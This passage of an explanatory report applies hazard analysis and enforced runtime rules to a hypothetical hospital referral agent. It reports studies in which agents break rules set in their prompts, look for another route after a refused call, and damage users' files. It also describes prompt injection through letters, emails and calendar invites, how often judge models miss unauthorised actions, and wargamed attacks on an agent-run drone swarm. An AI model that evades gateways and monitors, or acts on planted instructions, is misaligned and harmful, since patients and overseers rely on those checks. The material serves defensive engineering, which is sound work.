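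They also checked two hospital teams' FMEAs of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin against 22 incident reports from a three-year period. The teams had missed the kinds of failure described in nine of the reports, seven of which concerned omitted doses. The teams expected most failures to happen at least monthly, whereas staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. Staff don't report every incident, so the teams' estimates may have been closer to the true frequency, but underreporting doesn't explain why the teams overlooked omitted doses.

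The car industry has moved away from the risk priority number, which multiplies scores for severity, occurrence and detection. In an example from the trade magazine Quality Digest, a failure that can kill a customer (10 × 8 × 3) and one that causes minor annoyance (3 × 8 × 10) both score 240. Earlier guidance already required attention to any severity of 9 or 10, whatever the total. VDA QMC (2023), the quality centre of the German car industry association, states that an "action priority" has replaced the risk priority number. Teams look it up in a table that gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. This deals with the misspelled name, but the team still needs an occurrence score, which for a new agent is mostly a guess.

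### Assuming that the software fails

When nobody can estimate the probability of a harm, ISO 14971 has the manufacturer list the possible consequences and use them to evaluate and control the risk. In practice, this often means rating the risk by severity alone. IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, is stricter in that manufacturers assigning a safety class must assume the software will fail. The class then depends on how serious the harm could be and what protection exists outside the software.

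Harm can be unlikely even if the agent is assumed to fail every time. Manufacturers often split the probability of harm into the chance that a hazardous situation arises and the chance that it then injures someone. Suppose the agent always omits warfarin from the letter. The surgeon's staff ask every patient about blood thinners but miss 1 in 50 of those who take them, and 1 in 10 of the missed patients bleeds seriously. The risk for a patient on warfarin is then 1 in 500. These figures are invented, but a hospital could estimate them from its own surgical records long before it knew the agent's failure rate.

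The assumption helps the hospital find where it needs protection outside the agent. It is less useful for deciding whether to switch the agent on, because it treats a model that errs daily the same as one that errs once a decade. The hospital can use its test results for that decision.

The team also needs to avoid overestimating how much several safeguards reduce risk, because they may fail together. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives illustrative failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8% for a caregiver robot's three safety layers. If the failures were independent, all three layers would fail together 0.04% of the time. The assumed rate is ten times higher, at 0.4%, partly because the layers share a language model.

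### Rating an attack by its difficulty

Failure rates are even less useful for attacks, so security engineers often rate how difficult an attack would be instead. ISO/SAE 21434, the automotive security standard, does this in its threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Engineers list what needs protecting and how someone could damage it, and rate the impact on safety, finances, operations and privacy from negligible to severe. They then trace the possible attack paths and rate the feasibility of each from very low to high. Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. The organisation then avoids, reduces, shares or accepts the risk, and records its reasons if it shares the risk or accepts it based on assumptions.

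The standard leaves the method of rating feasibility open but gives three examples. The most detailed adds up points for five factors, which Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, set out as follows:

| Factor | Easiest for the attacker | Hardest for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | A day or less (0) | More than six months (19) |
| Expertise | Layman (0) | Several kinds of expert (8) |
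| Knowledge of the target | Public (0) | Strictly confidential (11) |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited (0) | Difficult (10) |
| Equipment | Standard (0) | Several custom-made items (9) |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Suppose an attacker wants to mail a letter with a prompt injection that makes the referral agent disclose too much. If an expert (6 points) would need up to six months (17 points) to find wording that works, the total is 23 and the feasibility is low. Once someone publishes the wording, a layman can copy it in an afternoon. The total falls to 0 and the feasibility becomes high, even though the agent hasn't changed.

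Breier and Hou found the same problem with attacks on car electronics. One attack, which uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt a security check, could receive any of the four ratings, depending on whether the method was already known and who the attacker was.

The other two examples in the standard have the opposite problem. One uses only the attacker's position, and the other uses part of a common scoring system for software weaknesses. Both rate any attack that needs physical access as very low, so a hospital analyst who classed a posted letter as physical access could dismiss an obvious way to attack the agent.

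Breier and Hou propose assuming that a component cannot resist an attack until there is evidence that it can. A hospital could apply the same rule to its agent by assuming that a stranger's injected instruction will work until the security team's tests show that the agent resists it. The hospital should also date each rating, since a newly published attack can make it obsolete overnight.

### Applying the method to an LLM assistant

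*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) adapted the automotive method to assistants that run on Google's Gemini models. It demonstrated prompt injections that arrived through ordinary emails, calendar invitations and shared documents, and rated 14 threats to users.

The analysis gave each threat separate ratings for financial, operational, safety and privacy impact, on a five-level scale from negligible to critical, and used the highest of the four. Stealing someone's emails was rated critical for privacy and negligible in the other three categories, so it counted as critical. This method suits a hospital well because a serious disclosure keeps its rating even if nobody loses money.

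The likelihood rating uses the automotive standard's five factors and adds a sixth, how much the victim has to do. Each factor is scored from 0 to 3, with 3 the easiest for the attacker. For example, equipment scores 3 if a laptop is enough, and victim involvement scores 2 if the attack needs only a common request, such as asking about the day's meetings. The average score determines the likelihood, from "very unlikely" (below 0.6) to "very likely" (2.4 or more). A table then combines likelihood with impact.

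| Risk rating | Threats before new defences | Threats after the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 4 | 0 |
| Very high | 2 | 0 |
| High | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 6 |
| Low | 1 | 4 |
| Very low | 0 | 4 |

Ten of the 14 threats were therefore high or worse before the defences, which is 71%, although the paper gives 73%.

Averaging the scores is a weakness because it can hide a major obstacle to an attack. An attack that requires secret details of how the assistant works scores 0 for knowledge, but if every other factor scores 3, the average of 2.5 still rates it "very likely". The scales also describe harm to only one user, so a hospital would need to account for the number of patients affected.

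The improved ratings are the researchers' own estimates for a combination of defences they proposed, such as isolating the assistant's component agents from each other and asking the user to confirm certain actions. With these defences, they gave every threat a total of 7 points across the six factors, an average of 1.17, which is just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". If each threat scored one more point on any factor, all of them would become "moderately likely" and the six medium risks would become high.

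Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google said it had since added more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and better detection of prompt injection, and had tested these measures internally. The ratings in the right-hand column don't measure how well Google's fixes work.

### Managing risk without probabilities

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, suggest avoiding probabilities when there is too little data. Conventional analysis multiplies each event's yearly frequency by its consequences and adds up the results:

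*R* = Σ *fᵢcᵢ*

Rating risks by failure rate requires a complete list of events and a frequency for each. Gutfraind and Bier consider that impractical for systems built on LLMs, particularly when attackers adapt to the defences. They catalogue more than 100 strategies from fields such as engineering and medicine, in five overlapping groups. The hospital examples here are invented.

| Group | Aim | Example for the referral agent |
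|---|---|---|
| Structural | Build a system that can withstand surprises | Staff take over when the agent behaves abnormally |
| Reactive | Notice trouble early and contain it | An alarm sounds when the agent opens unusually many records |
| Formal | Search for risks systematically | The team does a HAZOP or an STPA |
| Adversarial | Prepare for an opponent who adapts | A fake patient record that no real task needs reveals an intruder |
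| Multi-stage | Learn before committing fully | One clinic uses the agent before the others do |

There is little evidence that the catalogue helps. In an earlier project to reduce an LLM system's hallucinations, reviewers judged 15% of the strategies both highly promising and new to the project. Gutfraind co-wrote that study, and the figure counts promising ideas, not hallucinations prevented. Gutfraind and Bier warn that overlapping safety systems can cause new failures, as they did in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. They also recommend moving towards estimated frequencies as data accumulates.

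Leveson argues that nobody can know how likely a new, software-intensive system is to cause an accident before it has been used, and that data from older systems may not apply. Analysts who estimate the likelihood anyway tend to count what they have numbers for, such as hardware failures, and leave out design errors and unsafe interactions. She instead measures risk by the strength of the controls, which doesn't require a likelihood estimate.

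Regulators still ask for ratings, and a hospital with money for only three fixes has to choose which three. The catalogue suggests what to do about risks but doesn't rank them. Leveson's approach does allow a ranking, and it suits an agent because engineers can examine a control before anything goes wrong. But management can't use it to estimate whether to expect two wrong letters a year or 200, which matters when someone has to accept the remaining risk. It seems best to rank hazards by severity and the strength of their controls, and to use test results to check whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

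### One register for accidents and attacks

The hospital can keep accidental and adversarial causes in one register if it rates them on separate likelihood scales. A tested failure rate of up to 1% and a feasibility rating of "high" measure different things. Converting both to a 4 out of 5 would make them look comparable and hide where each came from.

Severity can share a scale, because the patient suffers the same loss whether or not someone intended it. Clinicians, privacy staff and patients should agree on examples for each level in advance, so that a disclosure doesn't automatically rank below an injury. Here are four illustrative entries:

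| Unsafe action and cause | Severity | Evidence on likelihood | Protection outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental: the letter omits a blood thinner because the agent trusted an old document | Death | No failures in 300 different letters, so up to 1% | The surgeon's staff ask about blood thinners |
| Adversarial: planted text makes the agent add psychiatric history | Lasting harm | Feasibility high until tested | None yet |
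| Adversarial: a letter goes to an address that an employee changed | Lasting harm | Feasibility high for anyone who can edit the directory | A second person phones the clinic to confirm |
| Accidental: the letter misspells the GP's name | Annoyance | 12 failures in 300 letters | None |

The team sorts the entries by severity, then by how weak the protection is. The planted text therefore comes before the changed address, and the misspelling comes last even though it is the only failure anyone has seen. Likelihood can break ties between two accidents or between two attacks. If the remaining budget can go toward preventing either an accident or an attack, but not both, management has to choose and should write down why, since no formula can reliably compare the two.

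Severity levels can also reduce how much people have to review. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) used them to sort warnings from an early-stage auditing agent. Across 220 runs on synthetic documents, fixed rules sent 243 warnings to people and 10,210 less serious ones to automatic tracking. But the monitors couldn't distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together obscured the difference. A short list of serious warnings therefore doesn't show that few serious errors occurred. Most of the researchers work for the company Reins AI, and they report no data from real use.

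Whoever accepts a risk should see it as a number of patients where possible, because a rate like "up to 1%" for the missing blood thinner may sound tolerable. If 2,000 of the hospital's 50,000 referrals each year are for surgical patients on blood thinners, and all 300 test letters were of that kind, a rate of up to 1% means up to 20 dangerous letters a year. The Clinical Safety Officer then has to decide whether the question from the surgeon's staff is enough protection for those patients.

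## Turning hazards into enforced limits on the agent

The hospital can use risk ratings to decide which hazards to work on first, but to prevent them, the team has to turn each safety constraint into something that software or a person can enforce while the agent is working.

### From a hazard to a rule

A constraint such as "only people and organisations entitled to patient data may be able to read it" is too general for a program to check. The team first narrows it to a requirement, which states what the system must do in a particular situation. The team then writes a rule that uses only facts the software has when the agent makes a call.

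*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) works through an example from Amazon Robotics, in which a robot carries goods around a warehouse where people work. The hazard is the robot moving fast near a person. The constraint limits it to 1 metre per second within 2 metres of someone, and to 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre. The matching requirement is to slow to 0.5 metres per second within two seconds if the robot's sensors degrade or it meets conditions unlike those in its training. A supervisor program, separate from the AI that steers the robot, would trigger the slowdown.

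The numbers make the requirement testable, but it omits the constraint's speed limit, as do the other seven requirements. A robot with healthy sensors could therefore drive past someone at full speed and still meet the requirement. Amazon had not yet piloted the proposed design, so there is time to fix this. A reviewer can find such gaps by checking, for each rule, whether the system could obey it and still be in the hazardous state.

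### Why instructions and second models are not enough

The easiest way to apply a constraint is to write it into the agent's instructions. Hong and colleagues list four things a control can do: prevent a hazard, make it less likely, lower the chance that it causes a loss, or make the loss less severe. An instruction only makes the hazard less likely, because the model may not follow it.

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) measured how much enforcement helps when the agent already has the rules. Their agents handled customer service for an airline and a shop, with the company's policy in the prompt. In half the runs, a separate program also checked each action against a formal version of the same policy and refused violations. With the program, the success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on shop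 tasks. The program refused at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model, and the success rate in those 33 rose by 31.1 percentage points. The agents had evidently been breaking the rules in their prompts, and after a refusal they often went on to complete the task correctly. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro's airline score fell slightly.

Developers can also have a second model judge each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a judge for a coding agent. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that tools return, so instructions planted in that text can't reach it directly. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. A stricter setting missed 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls.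 In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action.

A judge like this prevents many accidents, but an attacker can keep trying until an attack succeeds. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attacks easily bypassed more than a dozen defences that rely on a model to resist or detect them.

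Ordinary software gives the same answer every time it receives the same facts. The rule it applies may be badly written, or the facts may be wrong, but engineers can inspect both before anyone uses the agent.

### The calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to derive such rules from STPA. Its example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar, using three tools that list events, change an event and send an email. The user adds an "STD treatment appointment" for noon the next day, which clashes with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 PM, and the user agrees. The agent then reveals the medical appointment to colleagues in the email announcing the change, although nobody attacked it and all three tools worked.

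The losses include a leak of private information and attendees hearing about a change too late. Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements from them:

- Notification emails must contain only essential event details, and no private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user authorises it.
- Whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly notify all the other attendees.

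A model could interpret "essential" and "promptly" in many ways, so they turn the requirements into rules that software can check:

- **Information flow:** An event's details are private to anyone who isn't attending. Anything derived from them is at least as private. No email may contain data that is private to its recipient.
- **Ordering:** The agent must follow each change to an event directly with one email to every attendee.

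The information-flow rule stops the appointment's details from going to Bob because he isn't attending. Applying it requires no medical knowledge, and it would also block the details of a haircut appointment.

This is an example of information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where it can go. A confidentiality label can be a list of permitted readers. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read text derived from both. An integrity label records whether data comes from a trusted source, so a rule can stop a stranger's email from triggering a payment.

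The calendar agent's two rules conflict if read strictly. The meeting moved to 3 PM because of the private appointment, so the new time derives from private data and Bob is not allowed to see it. But the ordering rule requires an email telling him the new time. Doshi and colleagues let users confirm privacy labels, so the user could resolve the conflict by releasing the new time and keeping the reason private.

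They propose four levels of enforcement. The referral examples are illustrative:

| Level | What it does | Calendar agent | Referral agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Refuses a call | Private data can't go into an email | An unapproved letter can't go out |
| Require | Makes a step compulsory | Every attendee gets an email after a change | Every letter sent gets a note in the record |
| Allow | Lets a call proceed without asking | The first email to each attendee after a change | Reading the current patient's medication list |
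| Ask | Waits for a person to decide | Whether to include private information | Whether to open psychiatric notes |

Developers still have to choose how strict to make the limits. They could block all emails once the agent has listed the user's events, but the agent has to list events to find a clash, so it could never notify anyone of one. Hiding unrelated events before the agent writes the email would keep the appointment private and still let the agent send the email.

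A rule that requires an action is harder to enforce than one that blocks an action, because a gateway can refuse a call but can't make the model issue one. If the agent doesn't send a required email, ordinary software would have to send it instead, or refuse every other call until the agent sends it.

The rules also need labels that describe each tool. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that offers only a few optional hints about what a tool does. Doshi and colleagues would make every tool declare what it can do (such as read, write or execute), how confidential its data is and whether its output is verified. A label could also be "unsure", in which case the system would ask the user. An organisation can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but labels from outside suppliers would need certification or some other check.

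Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic. Its analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a set length for one that breaks a stated condition. The analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data into an external email when the rules were absent, but found none when they were added. Harmless sequences, such as rescheduling an event and emailing the participants, were still possible with the rules in place.

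This is good evidence that the rules are consistent with their purpose, but weak evidence of how a deployed agent would behave. The search covered a small Alloy model and sequences of limited length, and it assumed the labels were correct. It did not involve an LLM, and the program that would intercept real tool calls was still planned. In the Alloy model, a user's confirmation makes a disclosure acceptable, even though a real user might click "yes" without reading.

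### Two rules for the referral agent

The same steps give two rules for the illustrative referral agent, one about ordering and one about information flow:

| Step | Approval before sending | Access to psychiatric notes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | H-4: An action has taken effect without a reliable record of who or what decided on it | H-2: Patient data is where someone not entitled to it can read it |
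| Constraint | The system must record who or what decided on each action before it takes effect | Only people and organisations entitled to patient data may be able to read it |
| Requirement | A letter goes out only with the text and address that the clinician approved | The agent reads psychiatric notes only if the clinician has released them for this referral |
| Rule | Refuse `send_referral` unless the text and address match an approval for this referral | Refuse `read_record` for any section labelled "psychiatric" unless a release for this referral exists |

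Palumbo and colleagues write their rules in Datalog, a database query language. In that style, the approval rule would look like this:

```
Deny(call) :- SendReferral(call), not ApprovedExactly(call).
```

It means "refuse any call that sends a referral without an exactly matching approval". Other software must determine whether `ApprovedExactly` is true by comparing the letter with the stored copy. The approval screen must also show the address so that the clinician's approval covers it.

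Approvals should not carry over from one referral to the next. Palumbo and colleagues applied a similar limit to agents that look up drug safety data. Enforcing it reduced unapproved data retrievals from 40 in 15 runs to zero. All 15 answers were still correct, although the average run took 67 seconds instead of 59.

The psychiatric rule applies when the agent reads the record, before the psychiatric notes reach the model's supplier. If the agent read those notes, everything it wrote afterwards would carry the "psychiatric" label, and the gateway would have to refuse even a knee referral that didn't mention them.

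Both rules have gaps. A GP's scanned letter may mention depression but be labelled "correspondence", so the psychiatric rule would let the agent read it. The agent could also look for another route after a refusal, which *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes as behaviour by design. The booking form should therefore offer fixed choices, with no comments field that could hold a letter. Anthropic's coding agent stops and hands over to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and a hospital could set a similar limit.

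A hospital that buys an agent shouldn't assume that it comes with such checks. In the preprint *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, Cui (2026) scanned the code of 67 agent projects for sensitive operations, such as running commands or opening files, and found signs of a safeguard for only 12.88% of 23,866 such operations. Some safeguards may lie outside the code, and those in it may not work, so the hospital should ask the supplier to demonstrate a check refusing a forbidden action.

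### A wrong letter that breaks no rule

Suppose a GP writes that a patient's mole has doubled in size since spring, but the referral agent writes that it has been stable. The agent has read only what it is allowed to read, and the clinician has approved the exact text and the correct address, so the gateway sends the letter. The specialist offers a routine appointment while the mole, a melanoma, keeps growing. This is hazard H-1, in which a patient does not get a correct referral in time.

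Neither rule can catch this, because the gateway has no information on whether the mole has grown. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge the same limit, writing that information-flow control can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not against hallucinations or misreadings.

Rules can also miss attacks that resemble the legitimate task. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), 18 attacks succeeded despite enforcement. In 14 of them, the attacker's goal required the same type of action as the user's task, so a rule based on action type couldn't distinguish the two.

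Better design can reduce the number of things the model could get wrong. Ordinary software could copy the medication list from the record and quote the GP's sentence about the mole. The hospital could also send the patient a copy of the letter, since she knows the mole has grown.

### What enforcement costs in completed tasks

Most measurements of information-flow control in agents use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Attackers plant instructions in some of the material that the agent reads. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, used it to test a basic agent and their own design, FIDES. Palumbo and colleagues compared two sets of rules on it, and *SPA* (2026) tested an agent that plans its steps in advance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives results for an agent called TypeGuard. These are the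 shares of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Source | Agent or rules | Tasks | Without enforcement | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues | Basic agent | Office | 75.0% | 37.0% |
| | Basic agent | Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| | Basic agent | Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% |
| | Basic agent | Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| | FIDES | Banking | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Information-flow rules | All four | 79.0% | 32.2% |
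| | Provenance rules | All four | 79.0% | 57.3% |
| *SPA* | Planning agent | All four | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| *The LLMbda Calculus* | TypeGuard | Slack | 71.4% | 38.1% |

With enforcement, agents often completed less than half as many tasks as they did without it. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which a rule against acting on untrusted text forbids. The security gain varied. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the basic agent without enforcement and none with it. In *SPA*, only four of 949 attacks succeeded without enforcement, and stopping them lowered the agent's task completion rate by 24 percentage points.

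Better-designed limits prevent fewer tasks from being completed. FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the planning model's context and uses a second model, which has no tools, to answer narrow questions about it, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. However, FIDES completed fewer banking tasks than the basic agent even before enforcement. The provenance rules check whether the user requested an action and where its details came from, so the agent can still act after reading untrusted text. They stopped about as many attacks as the information-flow rules. Most of these results come from GPT-4o, so newer models may also do better.

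Kolluri and colleagues object that such comparisons are unfair, because an agent without enforcement would need a person to approve every consequential action. They built Prudentia, an agent that takes the rules into account when it plans. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without asking anyone, compared with 24.3% for an agent that had to ask each time. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document once, so if a trusted email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. The comparison assumes that people catch every attack they are asked about, which overstates how reliable human approval is.

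Labels also tend to spread, because anything an agent produces after reading sensitive data is labelled sensitive too. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this "label creep" without running an LLM. Dividing the work among more agents slowed the spread but could greatly increase the number of connections to monitor. Restricting sensitive tools to particular agents also helped. No arrangement prevented label creep, so the researchers conclude that systems need a controlled way to lower a label. The clinician's release of psychiatric notes does this for one referral. The hospital should also start each referral with an empty context so that labels and data don't carry over to the next patient.

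Blocking a task can itself be a hazard in a hospital, as when the filter held an urgent letter over a weekend. Before switching the rules on, the team should run them on past referrals and count how many correct letters they would have blocked.

### When human approval works

A clinician can catch the error about the mole if she knows the patient, sees the GP's sentence beside the agent's, and has time to read both. She must also be able to reject the letter without causing a long delay.

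Frequent requests make careful review less likely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the company also paid for a study that replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the 1,053 testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated judge blocked 89% of the same commands.

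Anthropic sells the product that includes this judge. The testers also weren't risking their own files, so a clinician would probably take more care. But independent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

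People may pay more attention to a whole plan than to single steps. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. A clinician who had to approve all four of the referral agent's tool calls would face at least 40 requests for ten referrals. If she approved only the finished letters, she would face ten requests, plus any to release psychiatric notes.

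Hospitals should be careful about copying other systems' exemptions from approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, lets its agents read freely and always asks for approval before submitting a job. Free reading suits logs and documentation, but opening the wrong patient's record is already a disclosure. The gateway can prevent this without asking for approval, by refusing to open any record except that of the patient the clinician is referring.

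### When to give the agent less to do

Doshi and colleagues accept that some high-stakes work may call for very limited autonomy or no agent. They also favour agents built for one task, because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent.

The referral task may not need an agent. Its steps are always the same, so ordinary software could carry out all of them except drafting the letter, and pass the model only the parts of the record it needs. The model would then have no tools, so planted text could still spoil a draft but couldn't make the model send a letter or open another record. An agent is more useful when the steps vary, for example when someone has to negotiate an appointment over several emails.

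Removing the tools doesn't fix the sentence about the mole. If tests show that the model often misstates symptoms and that clinicians often miss these errors, the hospital should stop using the model for suspected cancer, even if it still uses it to draft routine knee referrals. Letters written without the model also contain errors and arrive late, so the hospital should measure how often that happens before deciding that the model is worse.

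## Checking that the analysis is complete and keeping it current

Nobody can prove that a hazard analysis is complete, because that would require knowing every hazard, including any that everyone missed. A reviewer can still find many gaps by checking whether the parts of the analysis are consistent with each other, and more by asking people who haven't seen the analysis to attack the system. Some of this work must be repeated each time the agent changes.

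### Checks a reviewer can make

A reviewer can start by following each loss down to a test. Every loss needs at least one hazard, every hazard needs unsafe control actions (UCAs), every UCA needs a constraint, and every constraint needs a test that would reveal the system breaking it. Here are three such chains for the illustrative referral agent:

| Loss and hazard | Unsafe control action | Constraint | Test |
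|---|---|---|---|
| L-2, H-2: disclosure | UCA-3: The agent sends a letter containing parts of the record that the specialist does not need | The agent reads psychiatric notes only if the clinician has released them | Request an invented patient's psychiatric notes without a release, and check that the gateway refuses |
| L-1, H-1: late referral | UCA-6: The gateway keeps holding an approved letter for too long | A named person must decide before the time limit expires | Hold a test letter on a Friday evening and time the response |
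| L-3, H-3: false entry | The agent notes that the referral has gone out when sending has failed | The record may say "sent" only after the messaging software confirms delivery | None |

The third chain has no test, so nobody knows whether its constraint works. The first chain has every link, but psychiatric details in a GP's scanned letter could still get through. The reviewer therefore also has to ask whether each constraint would prevent its UCA.

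The next check is to count the commands. The team examined six commands for four types of UCA, which gave 24 slots in the table. Since then, the gateway has gained a "hold" command through the privacy filter, and the clinician has gained a command that releases psychiatric notes, so the table should now have 32 slots. The team should give a reason for any slot left empty. The control structure also includes commands that the team never examined, such as the supplier's command to replace the model. "The supplier replaces the model when the hospital has not tested the new one" is a UCA that could lead to any of the four hazards.

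The team should also write down what it has assumed. For the referral agent, the list might include:

- The surgeon's staff ask every patient about blood thinners.
- The gateway sees every tool call.
- The supplier announces each new model before using it.
- A clinic's address is correct once a second person has confirmed it by phone.

Each assumption needs an owner and a way to detect when it stops being true, which the assumption about the catalyst at Moerdijk lacked.

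Vague wording is easier to spot. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes a tool that automatically flags constraints containing words such as "adequate" or "timely", and constraints with no one named as responsible. By that standard, the referral team's constraint that every patient must have a referral "in the time their condition allows" is unfinished until clinicians set a time for each condition.

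Finally, the reviewer can compare the analysis with an existing list of hazard scenarios. In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), of the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, say that listing hazards from scratch is difficult and slow even for experts, and that long lists overwhelm their users. They used STPA to derive six common scenarios for systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. In one, the user can't correct a poor output. Checking the referral agent against this scenario reveals that the clinician has no command for recalling a sent letter. The six scenarios assume that a person acts on the system's answer, so they are less useful for an agent that acts on its own.

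### What an audit against SAE J3307 found

Reviewers can now check an STPA against a standard, SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), known as J3307. It sets out the terms, the steps, the order of activities and the expected deliverables. Organisations can use it to show that they have met a contract or regulation. A companion document, SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), gives advice on applying the method. MIT STAMP Workshop's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025) describes J3307 as the "what" and the companion document as the "how", and lists an example implementation plan among J3307's appendices. A hospital would normally follow J3307 by choice or because of a contract.

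In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) used the standard to audit a government-funded project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system. The engineers were talented, but the project wasn't producing what its sponsor expected. The auditors examined the team's documents, interviewed the people involved and scored 70 items from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed). Of these, 57 scored 0, ten scored 1, one scored 2, none scored 3 and two did not apply.

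The project began before the standard existed, so the scores look worse than they are. The more useful finding is that the team used STPA's vocabulary but hadn't done most of the activities. A reviewer who sees columns headed "hazard" and "unsafe control action" shouldn't assume that anyone carried out an STPA.

Thomas and Young blame the project's lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training and an implementation plan to organise reviews and quality checks. They say the US Air Force, by contrast, followed their recommended steps, including training and a facilitator, and took one to two weeks to apply STPA before flight-testing an aircraft flown by AI. Their explanation is plausible, but Thomas helped develop STPA and Young created STPA-Sec, and they say the audit kept people from concluding that "STPA doesn't work". One audit can't rule out that the method was also a poor fit for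 the project.

A hospital can decide before starting who attends, who reviews each step and who signs the result, which is the part of the advice that takes little effort. Thomas and Young also warn that long spreadsheets are not enough, and that the people who have to act need to see the most important findings. A team that did all this could score well on this kind of audit and still miss a hazard, because the audit mainly checks whether the team did the work.

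### A wargame on an agent-run drone system

A second team can look for missed hazards by attacking the system without seeing the first team's analysis. Walsh and colleagues tried this in an exercise at the Software Engineering Institute and presented it in March 2026. The invented system was a swarm of drones guarding the perimeter of a military base. One person told an LLM agent what the swarm should do, and the agent sent commands to the drones through a tool server. A separate vision model described the camera images.

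The defenders analysed the system with STPA-Sec and chose countermeasures. The attackers used a modified version of the same method but had no inside knowledge of the design. They asked what any such system must do and identified five responsibilities, all of which existed in the real design: planning the mission, avoiding obstacles, turning the plan into actions, keeping the drone on its route, and recognising and remembering what to report.

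Both teams listed the same four losses, though the defenders put injury first and the attackers put sensitive information first. Their hazards also mostly matched, but the defenders missed the hazard of a drone becoming uncontrollable.

The attackers proposed 21 attacks. The slides work through three, each meant to stop a drone from raising an alert about an unidentified person:

| Attack | Defenders' countermeasure | Outcome |
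|---|---|---|
| Disguise intruders as friendly troops | Printed tags that identify friendly troops to the cameras | Fails |
| Put patterns on intruders that make the vision model overlook them | Training and image processing that might weaken the patterns | Needs practical testing |
| Create ambiguous signals elsewhere, which the drone automatically goes to investigate | None | Succeeds |

Of the 21 attacks, 20 were relevant to the system, and the defenders had not anticipated 11. Three succeeded, seven partly succeeded and 11 failed. Other ideas included draining a drone's battery, flooding the human operator with alerts, and using false alarms to corrupt the agent's memory.

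Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks. It evidently helped with some attacks, but the defenders anticipated only 10 of the 21. No team used another method, so it is unclear whether that is a good result. The outcomes also seem to have come largely from judgement on paper, since all 21 attacks have an outcome even though, according to the slides, the attack using patterns needs practical testing.

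One exercise with drones can't show how many attacks a hospital would miss. The losses included sensitive information, but all three worked examples concern missed alerts. Many of the attacks were also physical, whereas someone attacking the referral agent would mostly use text.

The exercise shows that a competent team can follow a structured method and still miss a hazard that another team finds. It also shows that outsiders can guess a lot about a system from its job. For example, anyone who knows that a hospital uses an agent for referrals can work out that it reads records and writes and sends letters.

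The third attack may be the most useful for a hospital to consider, because it exploited a feature that worked as intended. The referral agent might stop and hand over to a person after several refused calls. An attacker could send letters full of planted instructions to provoke refusals, until urgent referrals were waiting in a queue of handovers to staff. A hospital could run a small wargame by giving a few people a one-page public description of the agent and an afternoon to plan attacks, then comparing their list with the analysis.

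### Language models as analysts

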